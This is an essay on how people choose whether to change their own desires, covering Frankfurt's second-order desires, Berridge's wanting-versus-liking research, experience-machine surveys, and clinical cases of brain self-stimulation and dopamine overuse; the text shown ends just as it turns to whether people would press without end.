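# What people choose when they can change their own desires, and what it suggests about AI agents

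## Desires about desires, and how a choice to change them is observed

People can change their own motivation as well as act on it. Addiction medicines, psychiatric drugs, brain electrodes, meditation and apps that block later choices all do this in some way, and doctors, psychologists and economists have recorded who accepts, refuses or gives up such tools. Theorists of artificial intelligence (AI) have asked a related question about software agents that could edit their own goals. Studying either subject requires distinguishing between wanting something and wanting to want it, and finding a way to tell from the outside which of the two a choice expresses.

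A smoker who has decided she should stop could take a drug that dulls her craving. She could lock her cigarettes away and give her sister the key. She could learn, as people do in meditation, to watch the craving rise and pass without acting on it. Or, if a surgeon were willing, she could get the pleasure of nicotine from an electrode instead. Any of these might end her smoking, but they would leave her with quite different desires, and someone who gladly accepted one might well refuse the others.

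### First-order and second-order desires

The usual terms come from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire about your own desires, such as wanting not to want the cigarette. Frankfurt thought that many animals have first-order desires but that only humans appear to form second-order ones.

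A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats narcotics addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients, but has no desire to take it. More commonly, a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. Frankfurt called this a second-order volition, and he called the desire that does move a person her will. On his account, her will is free when she is free to have the will she wants.

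Frankfurt illustrated this with three addicts who share the same physical condition and a craving they cannot resist. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything to overcome it, but always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he sides with the desire to refrain. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade. The wanton addict does not care which of his desires prevails, because he has no second-order volitions, which is how Frankfurt defines a wanton. An observer could not tell the three apart by counting their doses. Offering them a drug that abolished craving should distinguish at least two of them, since the unwilling addict has good reason to accept it and the willing addict has good reason to refuse.

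The smoker is presumably closest to the unwilling addict, but she may want only to avoid acting on the craving, or she may want the craving gone. The locked box is adequate for the first aim but does little for the second, because she will still crave cigarettes. *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011), a paper on the theory of practical reason, argues that second-order preferences do not override first-order ones when we assess ordinary actions, and that they bear only on actions that help change or maintain first-order preferences. If that is right, whether she lights a cigarette tonight is weak evidence about her second-order desires, and what she does about the craving itself is much better evidence.

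### Wanting and liking

Frankfurt used "want" broadly, to cover both felt desires and desires that come with no feeling. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge later distinguished wanting, the motivational pull towards something, from liking, the pleasure felt when one has it. The two usually go together, so it took an experiment to separate them.

In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, made rewards pleasant. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recount how Berridge and his colleagues tested this by injecting rats with a toxin that destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. The rats stopped wanting rewards but still liked them. They never again ate or drank of their own accord, or pursued any other reward. Yet when the experimenters ran a sweet solution into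 their mouths, the rats showed the normal facial signs of enjoyment, such as licking the lips, which human infants and apes also show. The rats could also still learn to dislike a taste. After training that paired the sweet taste with illness, they gaped and shook their heads at it.

Using a rat's facial expressions to measure pleasure was essential. A test in which an animal has to walk to food and eat it depends on motivation as well as pleasure, as the review *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* points out, whereas a taste delivered straight into the mouth requires no motivation. Later studies in humans fit the rat results. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) reports that drugs or diets that suppress dopamine lower people's ratings of how much they want more cocaine, heroin or food, but not their ratings of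 how much they like them.

Berridge also separates this cue-driven pull from more deliberate desires, which are based on expected outcomes. The smoker can therefore sincerely plan to stop, expect little enjoyment from the next cigarette, and still feel a strong urge to smoke at the sight of a lighter. In *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, Holton and Berridge (2014) argue that addicts may even consider their drug nasty and worthless in every respect and still want it, sometimes long after withdrawal is over. Nicotine is not strongly pleasurable, so an electrode that supplied only its pleasure might provide little and leave the craving unchanged.

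Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, doubts that the split between wanting and liking is so deep. He argues that a single specification of a goal, whether inherited or learned, explains both the work an animal does to reach the goal and the emotion it has when the goal arrives, and he calls the dissociation "apparent". The rat experiments show that wanting and liking can occur separately, but they rely on toxins and other drastic interventions, and they provide much less evidence about how often this happens in everyday human choices. The evidence that it happens in addiction is considerably stronger.

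### Five things a tool can do

The smoker's options differ in what they act upon. A further one belongs beside them, a treatment that changes her temperament in general.

| What the tool does | The smoker's version | What becomes of the craving |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers reward directly | An electrode that gives the pleasure of nicotine | It may persist, or shift to the electrode |
| Removes a craving | A drug that dulls the urge to smoke | It weakens, and her other desires stay much as they were |
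| Alters a lasting trait | A psychiatric drug that makes her calmer or less impulsive | It may weaken, as one effect among many |
| Restricts action | A locked box whose key her sister holds | It stays, but she cannot act on it |
| Loosens the hold of desire in general | Meditation | It may still arise, but it moves her less, as do other desires |

Direct reward differs from the other options because it need not serve any second-order desire. Rats and psychiatric patients have eagerly pressed buttons to stimulate their own brains, and a wanton could do the same. Removing a craving, by contrast, is what the unwilling addict wants. Altering a trait may also remove the craving, but it changes other things as well. If the smoker becomes calmer, she may smoke less and also worry less about her work, so an observer could infer very little about her attitude to smoking from her acceptance of the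 treatment.

Restriction can be surprisingly effective even though it doesn't change the desire. Holton and Berridge note that smokers on aeroplanes postpone the urge until the flight is over, and that airline pilots and anaesthetists who face random drug tests, and dismissal if they fail, are remarkably good at giving up drugs. Other people impose those restrictions, whereas the smoker who hands over her key imposes one on herself, usually because she expects to give the nearest reward too much weight when the moment comes.

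Trying to loosen all desires reflects a different ideal from Frankfurt's. Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, contrasts a person who relentlessly criticises her own desires with the Buddhist alternative of setting aside all desires except compassion. Frankfurt's smoker takes sides between the craving and the wish to stop, whereas a meditator might try to hold both less tightly.

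Sorting these changes by the device that produces them would be a mistake, because an electrode can deliver a pleasant jolt but can also create a new desire. Berridge mentions a man in Germany who had an electrode in his nucleus accumbens, a region central to motivation. When his doctors first switched it on, he remarked that he had never visited Cologne Cathedral and planned to go, and he went the next day.

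### What counts as evidence of choice

The easiest way to find out whether people want to change a desire is to ask them. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher, Cornelius and colleagues, 2024) analysed a 2022 national survey of American adults. Of the 28.8 million who smoked, 67.7 per cent wanted to quit. About half (53.3 per cent) had tried in the past year, and only 8.8 per cent had recently succeeded.

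The most obvious evidence that the smokers meant what they said is that half of them tried to quit. Some economists would still take the gap between their words and behaviour as a sign of insincerity, because they think people reveal their preferences through choices rather than talk. In *Are wireheads happy?*, the blogger Yvain recalls a similar argument about a poll in which two out of three New Yorkers said they would rather live somewhere else. According to that argument, they must have lied to the pollster, because they were free to leave and had not left. Yvain answers that behaviour may follow wanting while the stated preference follows enjoyment, in which case nobody lied.

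Stated preferences have other weaknesses. A smoker who says "I want to quit" is expressing a wish about her conduct, and she may have no view on whether she would like the craving itself to disappear. She may also say it because it sounds respectable. And people have limited access to their own motives. In one experiment that Berridge describes, thirsty volunteers saw happy faces flashed too briefly to notice. They then poured and drank more of a fruit drink than volunteers who had seen neutral faces, and were willing to pay more for it, but their reported mood had not changed.

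Take-up, the share of people offered a tool who accept it, at least measures something they did. Among the American smokers who tried to quit, 38.3 per cent used counselling or medication, or roughly a fifth of all smokers. The rest did not necessarily refuse help, because some may never have been offered it. Only about half of the smokers who saw a health professional that year received any advice to stop, and Newsday, a New York newspaper that covered the survey, reported that insurance and other financial barriers keep some people from treatment. Doctors control access still more tightly when the tool is an implant or a prescription drug, so a low figure may reflect their caution rather than the patient's.

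Clinical trials have the opposite bias. People who volunteer for a trial of an anti-craving drug already want to crave less, so a high rate of acceptance among them is weak evidence about smokers in general. A severely depressed patient who agrees to brain surgery is trying to escape depression, so we can't safely infer that a healthy person would accept the same operation to become more cheerful.

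The dose a person chooses looks more informative, since she can adjust it with experience, but some tools act on the system that makes the choice. Berridge reports that 15 per cent or more of patients with Parkinson's disease who take newer drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly develop compulsions, such as gambling or shopping, and that some take far more of the medication than their doctors intended. These patients do not seem to get more pleasure from what they pursue, and the compulsions typically decline when the dose is lowered. A rising dose in such a patient is therefore evidence of wanting, but hardly evidence that he approves of the change in his desires.

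Choices and reports can contradict each other within a single session. Robinson and Berridge describe cocaine users who could press one button for saline and another for a dose of cocaine too low to feel. The users pressed the cocaine button more, but insisted that both buttons gave a placebo and that they had sampled them equally.

Nguyen and Berridge (2025) describe an extreme case in *Wanting what hurts*. They used laser light to stimulate neurons in the amygdala, a region that helps give things motivational significance, whenever a rat came close to a metal rod that gave electric shocks. Control rats soon learned to keep away and took an average of 1.75 shocks a day. The stimulated rats took about 14, and climbed over a barrier to reach the rod. When the experimenters turned the laser off, contacts fell almost at once to less than a quarter of their earlier level. Stimulation may have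 dulled the pain somewhat, but the rats still flinched, which suggests that the shocks still hurt. Some of the rats would not work for the laser alone but still sought out the rod, so a liking for the laser does not explain the result.

Retention, the share of a tool's initial users who still use it after a stated time, shows whether people keep the tool once they have lived with the result, but it mixes more motives than the other measures do. A smoker may stop taking a craving drug because it has worked, or because it makes her sick, although she would love to be rid of the craving. Another patient may stay on a drug he dislikes because withdrawal is worse. The length of observation also matters. A success rate of 8.8 per cent is consistent with figures from the CDC, the US public health agency, showing that 66.5 per cent of adults who had ever smoked had quit by 2021. If 8.8 per cent of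 smokers quit each year and none relapsed, two thirds would have stopped after about twelve years.

A person may also try to undo the change. A considered request to remove an implant, made by someone who has lived both with and without it, is probably the clearest judgment a person can give on the change. Relapse is much harder to interpret. Holton and Berridge observe that people who have been through withdrawal are far more likely to take up a drug again than people who never started, even though they know the consequences from experience, and that cues from the old habit typically trigger the relapse. A smoker who buys a packet after a year without cigarettes has reversed the change in practice, but she may not think quitting was a mistake. Someone who never tries to undo a change may be content with it or may have no way to go back, and some tools may have removed the desire that would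 have led her to object.

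## What people say they would choose

Few healthy people are ever offered a brain implant or a new temperament, so most of what we know about their attitudes comes from asking them to imagine the offer. Their answers have the weaknesses of all stated preferences. But an imaginary offer has one advantage over a clinical one, because the questioner can stipulate that the tool works perfectly and has no side effects, so people are deciding only whether they want the change itself.

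### Nozick's machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked his readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they desired. It would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank. You would choose your experiences from a large library, two years' worth at a time, and once inside you would believe that everything was really happening. Other people could plug in as well, so nobody would need you to stay outside. Nozick expected his readers to refuse, and drew a conclusion from the refusal. His argument runs roughly as follows:

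1. The machine would give you any experiences you wanted, so your life would feel at least as good from the inside as any life you could have outside it.
2. If nothing mattered to you except how your life feels from the inside, you would plug in.
3. You would not plug in, even after setting aside any doubts about the machine and any duties to other people.
4. Therefore something matters to you besides how your life feels from the inside.

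Philosophers have usually wanted the stronger conclusion that hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it, is false. Reaching that conclusion takes a further step, because people can value things that are not good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* suggests that this step works best as an inference to the best explanation. If reality matters in itself to most people, the most likely reason is that it really is valuable. The first four lines of the argument are enough to predict what people will choose. That prediction depends almost entirely on the third line, which Nozick supported only by inviting readers to consult their own reactions.

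He gave three reasons for refusing. We want to actually write the novel or make the friend, not just feel as if we had. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or witty. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

The second reason led him to imagine a transformation machine, which would turn you into any sort of person you wished to be while you remained yourself. He thought that surely nobody would use it to become an ideal person and then enter the experience machine. He did not ask separately whether people would use the transformation machine and then get on with their lives, which is much closer to the choice a psychiatric drug presents. He found all such machines disturbing because they would live our lives for us. In 1989 he added that he did not object to using the experience machine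 in limited doses, and that a short time in it might even change a person in ways that helped her afterwards.

Nozick's machine would provide a whole imaginary life, with friends and achievements. The blog post *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* describes a cruder offer, closer to the smoker's electrode. Scientists would give you the greatest possible pleasure for an abnormally long life, and then launch you into deep space where nobody could interfere. The post reports that most people turn this down too, but gives no figures.

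### Finding out that you are already inside

If people refuse the machine because they value reality, they should also choose to leave it if they learn they have always been inside. De Brigard (2010) put this choice to students in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* They were undergraduates with no previous exposure to philosophy, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. They were asked to imagine that a stranger comes to their door, explains that because of a mistake their entire life has been a computer program, and asks whether they would like to leave.

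De Brigard told one group of students nothing about their life outside, and 54 per cent chose to return to it. Another group was told that they were really inmates of a maximum security prison, and only 13 per cent chose to return. A third group was told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and half still chose to stay. In another version, life outside was nothing like the life the students had known, and 59 per cent chose to stay (cited in Weijers, 2013, *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*).

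The prison result is easy to explain without any attachment to one's present life, since most people would rather avoid prison. The Monaco result is better evidence of such attachment, because half the students said they would stay even though leaving would have given them a real and presumably more pleasant life. De Brigard concluded that people are averse to leaving the life they have been experiencing, virtual or real. He attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, and thought it could also explain why people refuse Nozick's machine.

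Psychologists have found this bias in more ordinary decisions. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) describes students who were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. Only about 10 per cent swapped when offered the chance, although random assignment should have given about half of them the item they liked less. In a study of electricity customers, some had a reliable but expensive supply and others had a cheaper, less reliable one. About 60 per cent of each group preferred the arrangement they already had, and 6 per cent preferred the other group's.

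The effect has held up fairly well. In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues gave more than 600 American participants four decisions from the 1988 study that first demonstrated it. They found strong support for the effect in three, including choices of investments and jobs, but not in the choice of car colour.

De Brigard's own evidence is much weaker. He had about 24 students in each group (Weijers 2018, *Experience Machine Experiments*), so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is about one student. He also never gave Nozick's original question to the same students, so it is hard to say how much reversing the question changed their answers.

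Even at face value, the results don't show that attachment to the present explains every choice. Slightly more than half of the first group were prepared to give up the only life they had known for a reality they knew nothing about. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) also objects that reversing the question doesn't remove the bias, because the bias then favours the machine. Weijers shares this objection. If attachment to the present biases people against the machine in Nozick's version and towards it in De Brigard's, neither version can show what people would choose without that attachment.

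### What remains when the present state counts for less

Weijers tried to build a version that favoured neither side. He first gave Nozick's original to 79 first-year students, and 84 per cent chose reality, but many of their written explanations had little to do with reality. By his count, about a third of those who refused the machine had rejected the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Training in philosophy does not seem to help much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later study by Löhr in which such failures of imagination affected 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople.

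Weijers then changed the story in stages. Removing these distractions raised acceptance of the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking what a stranger should do, instead of what the students would do themselves, added another 12. In the final version, the stranger, Boris, had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences, so neither option simply continued his life. That added 12 more points, and about 55 per cent thought Boris should choose the machine.

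On these figures, balancing the status quo accounts for less than a third of the total shift. Attachment may account for more, since people are presumably less attached to a stranger's life than to their own. But distrust of the machine seems to have mattered at least as much as either of these.

Boris's machine also offered him far more pleasure than reality did, and Rowland points out that someone could value reality and still think it worth giving up for that much more pleasure. So he rewrote the story to make both lives equally happy. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said Boris should choose the real life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises the survey for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that he asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

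The reply seems adequate, but when two lives are equally happy, anyone who gives reality the slightest weight will choose the real one. Rowland's survey is therefore good evidence that most people care about something besides experience, as Nozick's fourth line requires, but very weak evidence of how much they care. A small majority recommended the more pleasant machine to Boris, which suggests that many would give up reality for enough pleasure. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, likewise denies that majority support for a modified machine shows that most people are open to hedonism.

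Some apparent inertia may also be loyalty to particular people. The philosopher Basil Smith suggested that those who refuse to leave the machine are holding on to things of value, such as their relationships and their home. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, tested part of this idea. He asked 140 American adults to consider a permanent place in a machine that would supply enhanced versions of all their favourite people, and 42 per cent thought they should accept. In a second version, given to another 101 adults, their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and would be out of reach either way, and 68 per cent thought they should accept. The simulated company was the same in both versions, so the loss of the real people outside presumably explains the difference.

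It is debatable whether this is a bias. In his earlier paper on intuitive biases, Weijers argued that it is irrational to prefer real family ties to simulated ones that feel the same or better. That follows only if feeling is all that counts, which is the point in dispute. A woman who would rather keep her actual sister than a flawless imitation is not obviously making a mistake. Someone who prefers her present life only because it is her present life is more plausibly making one, but it is hard to distinguish these two kinds of preference with a survey.

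The machine's appeal also seems to depend on people's present lives. In an exploratory analysis of the same survey, Weijers found that people who had felt more depressed during the previous week were more likely to accept, as were people more interested in virtual reality. He tested many possible predictors without correcting for how many he tested, so either link could be due to chance. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still attributes the refusals to status quo bias and risk aversion, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

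### Pills that change the person

People are much more willing to take a pill that gives them pleasant experiences than to enter an experience machine. In a 2018 study by Hindriks and Douven, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 53 per cent would take the pill and 29 per cent would enter the machine. The pill would let people keep their surroundings, their friends and their freedom to act, all of which they would give up in the machine's tank. It would change how they felt but not what they perceived, so they would still be living in the real world, though perhaps with feelings that did not suit it. When the researchers offered a pill that improved a person's general functioning, 89 per cent said yes, according to the website Societas.

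A general attachment to the present state can't easily explain that last figure, because a pill that makes someone function better also changes her present state. People appear to distinguish between kinds of change. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of young, healthy people's willingness to take drugs that would enhance their social, emotional and cognitive traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to their identity, such as being comfortable in company, than less fundamental ones, such as the ability to concentrate.

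People's reluctance to take an enhancement had more to do with who they would be afterwards than with moral disapproval of changing personality. Concern about who one would become was also Nozick's second reason for staying out of the tank. How morally acceptable people found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but did not predict whether they were willing to take it. A person could think that everyone should be free to take a pill for social ease and still not want it for herself.

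Riis and colleagues then varied the advertising while keeping the trait the same. Some taglines presented a drug as enhancing the fundamental self, and others as enabling it, in effect promising to help buyers be who they already were. The enabling taglines raised interest in a drug for a fundamental trait and eliminated the preference for enhancing less fundamental traits.

This supports the idea that people care whether a change expresses or replaces who they think they are. It also shows how easily someone else can influence their answer. Nozick noticed a similar ambiguity in psychoactive drugs, which some people see as small experience machines and others as routes to a deeper reality. A shy man might see his shyness as part of his character or as something that hides it, and a single line of advertising may switch him from one view to the other. Patients who take mood-altering drugs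 may find it more natural to see what they want to lose as hiding their character, because they can blame it on an illness.

All of these people were answering questions about hypothetical machines and pills. Smith objected that someone who imagines such a choice is not in the state of mind of someone who faces it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a strength, because a detached judgment may be a better guide to what is valuable. But it makes the answers less useful for forecasting behaviour. A reader who commented on *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* predicted that the streets would be empty if the experience machine existed and were easy to get, citing the hold that the online game World of Warcraft has on its players.

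The answers can at least be tested against behaviour. The studies of pills suggest that people accept changes that seem to help them as they are, and refuse changes that seem to turn them into someone else. If the smoker regards her craving as foreign to her, she should readily take a drug that dulls it. She should be warier of a drug that makes her calmer, unless she believes she was a calm person all along. If people were simply attached to the present, they would instead hesitate over every change, and then cling to whatever they had become used to, regardless of what it had done to them.

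## Rewarding one's own brain by electrode or drug

A few people have had something close to the smoker's imaginary electrode, which they could control themselves with a button or dial. Many more take drugs that act on the brain's reward circuits. Nearly all of these people were seriously ill when they started, and most of the evidence on electrodes comes from studies of single patients. The popular idea of what such a device would do to a person therefore comes in large part from experiments on rats.

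### Olds's rats and Heath's patients

In the 1950s the psychologist James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the spot in an open enclosure where it had received a current through an electrode in its brain. When he and Peter Milner let the rat switch on the current itself, it worked energetically and persistently to do so, according to Pallikaras and Shizgal's *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022). Olds and Milner published the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). Two years later Olds wrote that a hungry rat often ignored food to keep stimulating itself, and he called the stimulated brain sites pleasure centres.

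By the end of his career he was no longer sure that the stimulation was pleasurable, as Berridge and Kringelbach (2015) point out in *Pleasure systems in the brain*. They describe a 1991 experiment in which stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, a typical self-stimulation site, made rats eat at least four times as much as usual. The rats showed no extra enjoyment of a sweet taste and, if anything, seemed disgusted by it. The current might still have produced a pleasure unrelated to food, but rats can't report whether it did.

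The psychiatrist Robert Heath, at Tulane University in New Orleans, implanted electrodes in psychiatric patients, gave some of them buttons to press, and collected their reports of how the stimulation felt. Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) concerns two of these patients, who appear to be the two that Delgado (1969) describes in *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*. One had narcolepsy, which made him fall asleep against his will. He carried a small stimulator for 17 weeks, and a counter recorded how often he stimulated each of several points in his brain. He stimulated the septal region, deep in the frontal lobes, most often. He reported that this button made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach it and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy. The other patient, who had epilepsy,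 also pressed his septal button most often. He enjoyed it, and it often brought on sexual thoughts.

Heath concluded that patients will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. The man with narcolepsy had at least two such reasons. Pressing the button kept him awake, which made it worth doing however it felt, and it brought him close to a climax, so he may have pressed again because he hadn't reached it. A count of his presses doesn't separate these from presses made for pleasure.

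Heath's best-known patient, B-19, was a depressed and suicidal 24-year-old man with a drug problem. The military had expelled him for homosexual tendencies, according to the BBC's *The science of addiction*. Heath set out to change his sexual orientation. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality* lists Heath's two papers on the case, one of them titled "Septal Stimulation for the Initiation of Heterosexual Behavior in a Homosexual Male". Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that B-19 pressed his button some 1,500 times in one three-hour session, about once every seven seconds, and protested vigorously when the session ended.

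Heath wrote that the current gave the man feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth. Berridge and Kringelbach object that Heath never quoted him calling it pleasant or described him showing any sign of enjoyment. The current made him want sex more instead of taking its place, just as it made him want to press the button again.

B-19 is weak evidence about what anyone would choose, because the purpose of the experiment was coercive. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants*, a blog post on these cases, describes him as consenting, but he was a suicidal patient in the care of a doctor who regarded his desires as a fault to correct. Heath decided where the electrode went, when the man had the button and when he gave it back. The presses show that the current had a powerful hold on him once it was there, but not that he would have asked for it in other circumstances, still less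 that he wanted the change in his desires that Heath was after. Some caution about the programme's other successes seems wise too, because *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) found that nearly everything professional journals and the press published about it for almost twenty years was admiring, and that sharp public criticism began only in the early 1970s.

### The woman with the dial

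The fullest record of a person rewarding her own brain comes from a pain clinic. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, in a nucleus that relays touch and pain from the body. She had suffered for years from the effects of a slipped disc, according to *The Erotic Button*, a retelling of the case in the newsletter A Chemical Mind. Surgery, acupuncture and many drugs had not helped, and she had a history of alcohol abuse. An earlier electrode had relieved the pain for six months and then stopped working. The new one also helped for a few months.

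Soon after the operation she noticed that the current produced erotic sensations. She could adjust its strength with a dial, and she found the effect was greatest when she ran the stimulator continuously at 75 per cent of its maximum and added frequent short bursts at full power. She became aroused but did not reach orgasm.

At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and personal hygiene. She developed a chronic ulcer on the tip of the finger she used to turn the dial. She often tampered with the device to get more current. She carried on despite several episodes of racing heartbeat, and even though the stimulation caused weakness and numbness on the left side of her body. During the last two years the case report covers, she also had frequent anxiety attacks, felt detached from herself, drank water compulsively and did almost nothing else. At times she begged her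 family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she demanded it back after a short break.

It is unclear how much she liked the current. The case report calls the early response pleasurable, and Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* says the stimulation felt so good that she ignored every other discomfort. *The Erotic Button* reports that she called it "pleasant discomfort", and the newsletter claims that she cannot have felt pleasure. That claim is too strong, because people can enjoy a sensation while it ruins them. But Berridge, who commented on the case for the newsletter, seems right that nobody would choose such an electrode based on her description. Any pleasure she felt seems much too weak to explain the ulcer and the tampering.

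Her behavior, by contrast, clearly shows wanting. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that electrodes of this kind often produce wanting on its own, and that a person may mistake the eager anticipation for pleasure. The same state can easily turn into frustration, and they compare it to the torment of Tantalus, whose food and drink were always just out of reach. A sensation that keeps approaching a climax without reaching it fits this account well, and Heath's patient with narcolepsy described something very similar. But the account wasn't tested in her case, because nobody measured her liking separately from her wanting, as Berridge did with his rats. Relief from pain probably explains little of her later use, because the pain had returned by then, but she may have been escaping some kind of withdrawal.

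Her pleas to her family are the best evidence that any of these patients had a desire about their own desire for the current. A wanton, in Frankfurt's sense, would have had no reason to ask. She resembles his unwilling addict, and she relied on her relatives to keep the current from her, as the smoker relied on a locked box. This failed because the relatives gave in, whereas an airline pilot who wants to take drugs cannot escape a random test by getting relatives to give in.

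Still, the pleas leave some doubt about what she wanted. Asking relatives to limit access to a stimulator is a smaller request than asking a surgeon to remove the electrode. Perhaps she wanted the craving gone, or perhaps she only wanted to use the device less. Her demands to have it back are also ambiguous, because her family would have seen the same behaviour whether or not she agreed with the craving. She may have still thought she should do without the device but been overpowered. Or the craving may have changed her opinion too, so that for an hour or two she was a willing addict, sincerely believing she should have it, until she next begged for help.

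*Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*, a paper on consent and free will in deep brain stimulation (DBS), also uses Frankfurt's unwilling addict. In DBS, implanted electrodes send current to a chosen part of the brain. The paper applies Frankfurt's idea to patients who lose control of their impulses during treatment. One, a 64-year-old man, attacked hospital staff and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. We can't tell from the attempted thefts alone whether he endorsed the impulse or rejected it.

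*Self-stimulatory behavior associated with deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Morgan and colleagues, 2006) describes a milder case. The patient had an electrode in his right subthalamic nucleus, a common target for treating the movement symptoms of Parkinson's. He discovered that switching the stimulator on and off gave him a "morphine like" sensation, and according to Mind Hacks he grew quite fond of it. He seems to have liked the sensation as well as wanted it, and there is no sign that he struggled as the woman with the dial did.

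Other patients have had different experiences with the same target. Berridge and Kringelbach mention a woman who, when the current first came on, acted as if she were in love with two neurologists and tried to embrace and kiss people. She went on to buy clothes without restraint, and later became convinced that her sons were conspiring to get her money. *Anatomical Correlates of Uncontrollable Laughter With Unilateral Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a man who felt so giddy and euphoric when his doctor raised the voltage to about 3 volts that the urge to laugh kept him from speaking. Unlike this man, Morgan's patient was giving himself the current.

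### Patients who raise their own doses

Far more people can reward their own brains with tablets than with electrodes. Most patients with Parkinson's disease take levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Some take much more than they need to control their movements, or keep pressing their doctors for higher doses. Neurologists call this dopamine dysregulation syndrome. It often occurs alongside the compulsive gambling and shopping that these drugs can cause, but patients with the syndrome are pursuing the drug itself.

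Patients with the syndrome keep taking the extra doses even when these cause severe involuntary movements. Some hoard tablets. They resist their doctors' attempts to reduce the dose, and the attempts usually fail. According to *Dopamine Dysregulation Syndrome and Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus*, patients say they take the extra doses to avoid the anxiety, low mood or fear that comes on when a dose wears off. Berridge and Kringelbach similarly think that part of the benefit of much brain stimulation may be relief from unpleasant states.

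*Impulsive and Compulsive Behaviors in Parkinson's Disease* reports the syndrome in 15 of 364 patients (4.1 per cent) at a British specialist clinic and 7 of 202 (3.4 per cent) at an Italian one. According to the review, these figures are too low because patients are embarrassed to talk about their behaviour. *Successful DBS* (Strothjohann, Holzinger and colleagues, 2016) describes three men diagnosed with the syndrome who were unhappy after technically successful brain surgery. All three denied misusing levodopa, and one knowingly gave false answers on a questionnaire. The clinic figures could also be too high, because specialist clinics may see more than their share of difficult patients.

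Liang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Predictors of dopamine dysregulation syndrome in patients with early Parkinson's disease*, found a much larger figure. In their records of 251 patients with early Parkinson's disease, 47 (18.7 per cent) developed the syndrome within five years. Earlier studies had found between 2.2 and 10.4 per cent. But Liang and colleagues identified cases by a single item on a rating scale, and six of 283 patients already met that criterion at the start of the study, when none had taken any medication for Parkinson's disease in the previous 60 days. Those six could not have been overusing the medication, so the item must pick up something else, most likely other compulsive behaviour. The true rate of drug overuse in this group is probably a good deal lower than 18.7 per cent.

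The same problem affects the risk factors. At any given time during the study, patients with compulsive shopping were 3.9 times as likely as others to develop the syndrome. The ratio was 3.3 for compulsive eating and 3.1 for hypersexuality. If the rating item partly measures compulsive behaviour, these associations are partly circular. Anxiety, with a ratio of 4.0, is less open to this objection, and it fits the patients' own explanation that they take the drug to escape fear and low mood. Patients with the mildest movement symptoms were also at higher risk, perhaps because they were younger. Other studies have linked the syndrome to an early onset of Parkinson's disease, a history of psychiatric illness and an impulsive personality. Liang and colleagues found the highest risk with dopamine agonists, whereas an earlier study found it with levodopa.

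Lowering the dose seems to weaken the desire for more in many patients. Evidence comes from brain stimulation, which relieves the movement symptoms and so lets doctors cut the drugs. *Medications, Deep Brain Stimulation, and Other Factors Influencing Impulse Control Disorders* reports a study of 110 patients that found less of this behaviour a year after surgery. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* describes a separate comparison, in which the reduced medication largely explained an early fall in impulsive behaviour after surgery and the current itself explained little. Strothjohann's three patients were exceptions. One moved well after his operation but insisted he was constantly undermedicated and took uncontrolled doses of fast-acting levodopa.

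It is hard to tell whether such patients endorse their desire for the drug. A man who hides tablets or lies on a questionnaire expects other people to object, but he may or may not object himself. Few of them seem to have asked someone to take the supply away, as the woman with the dial did.

### Would people press without end?

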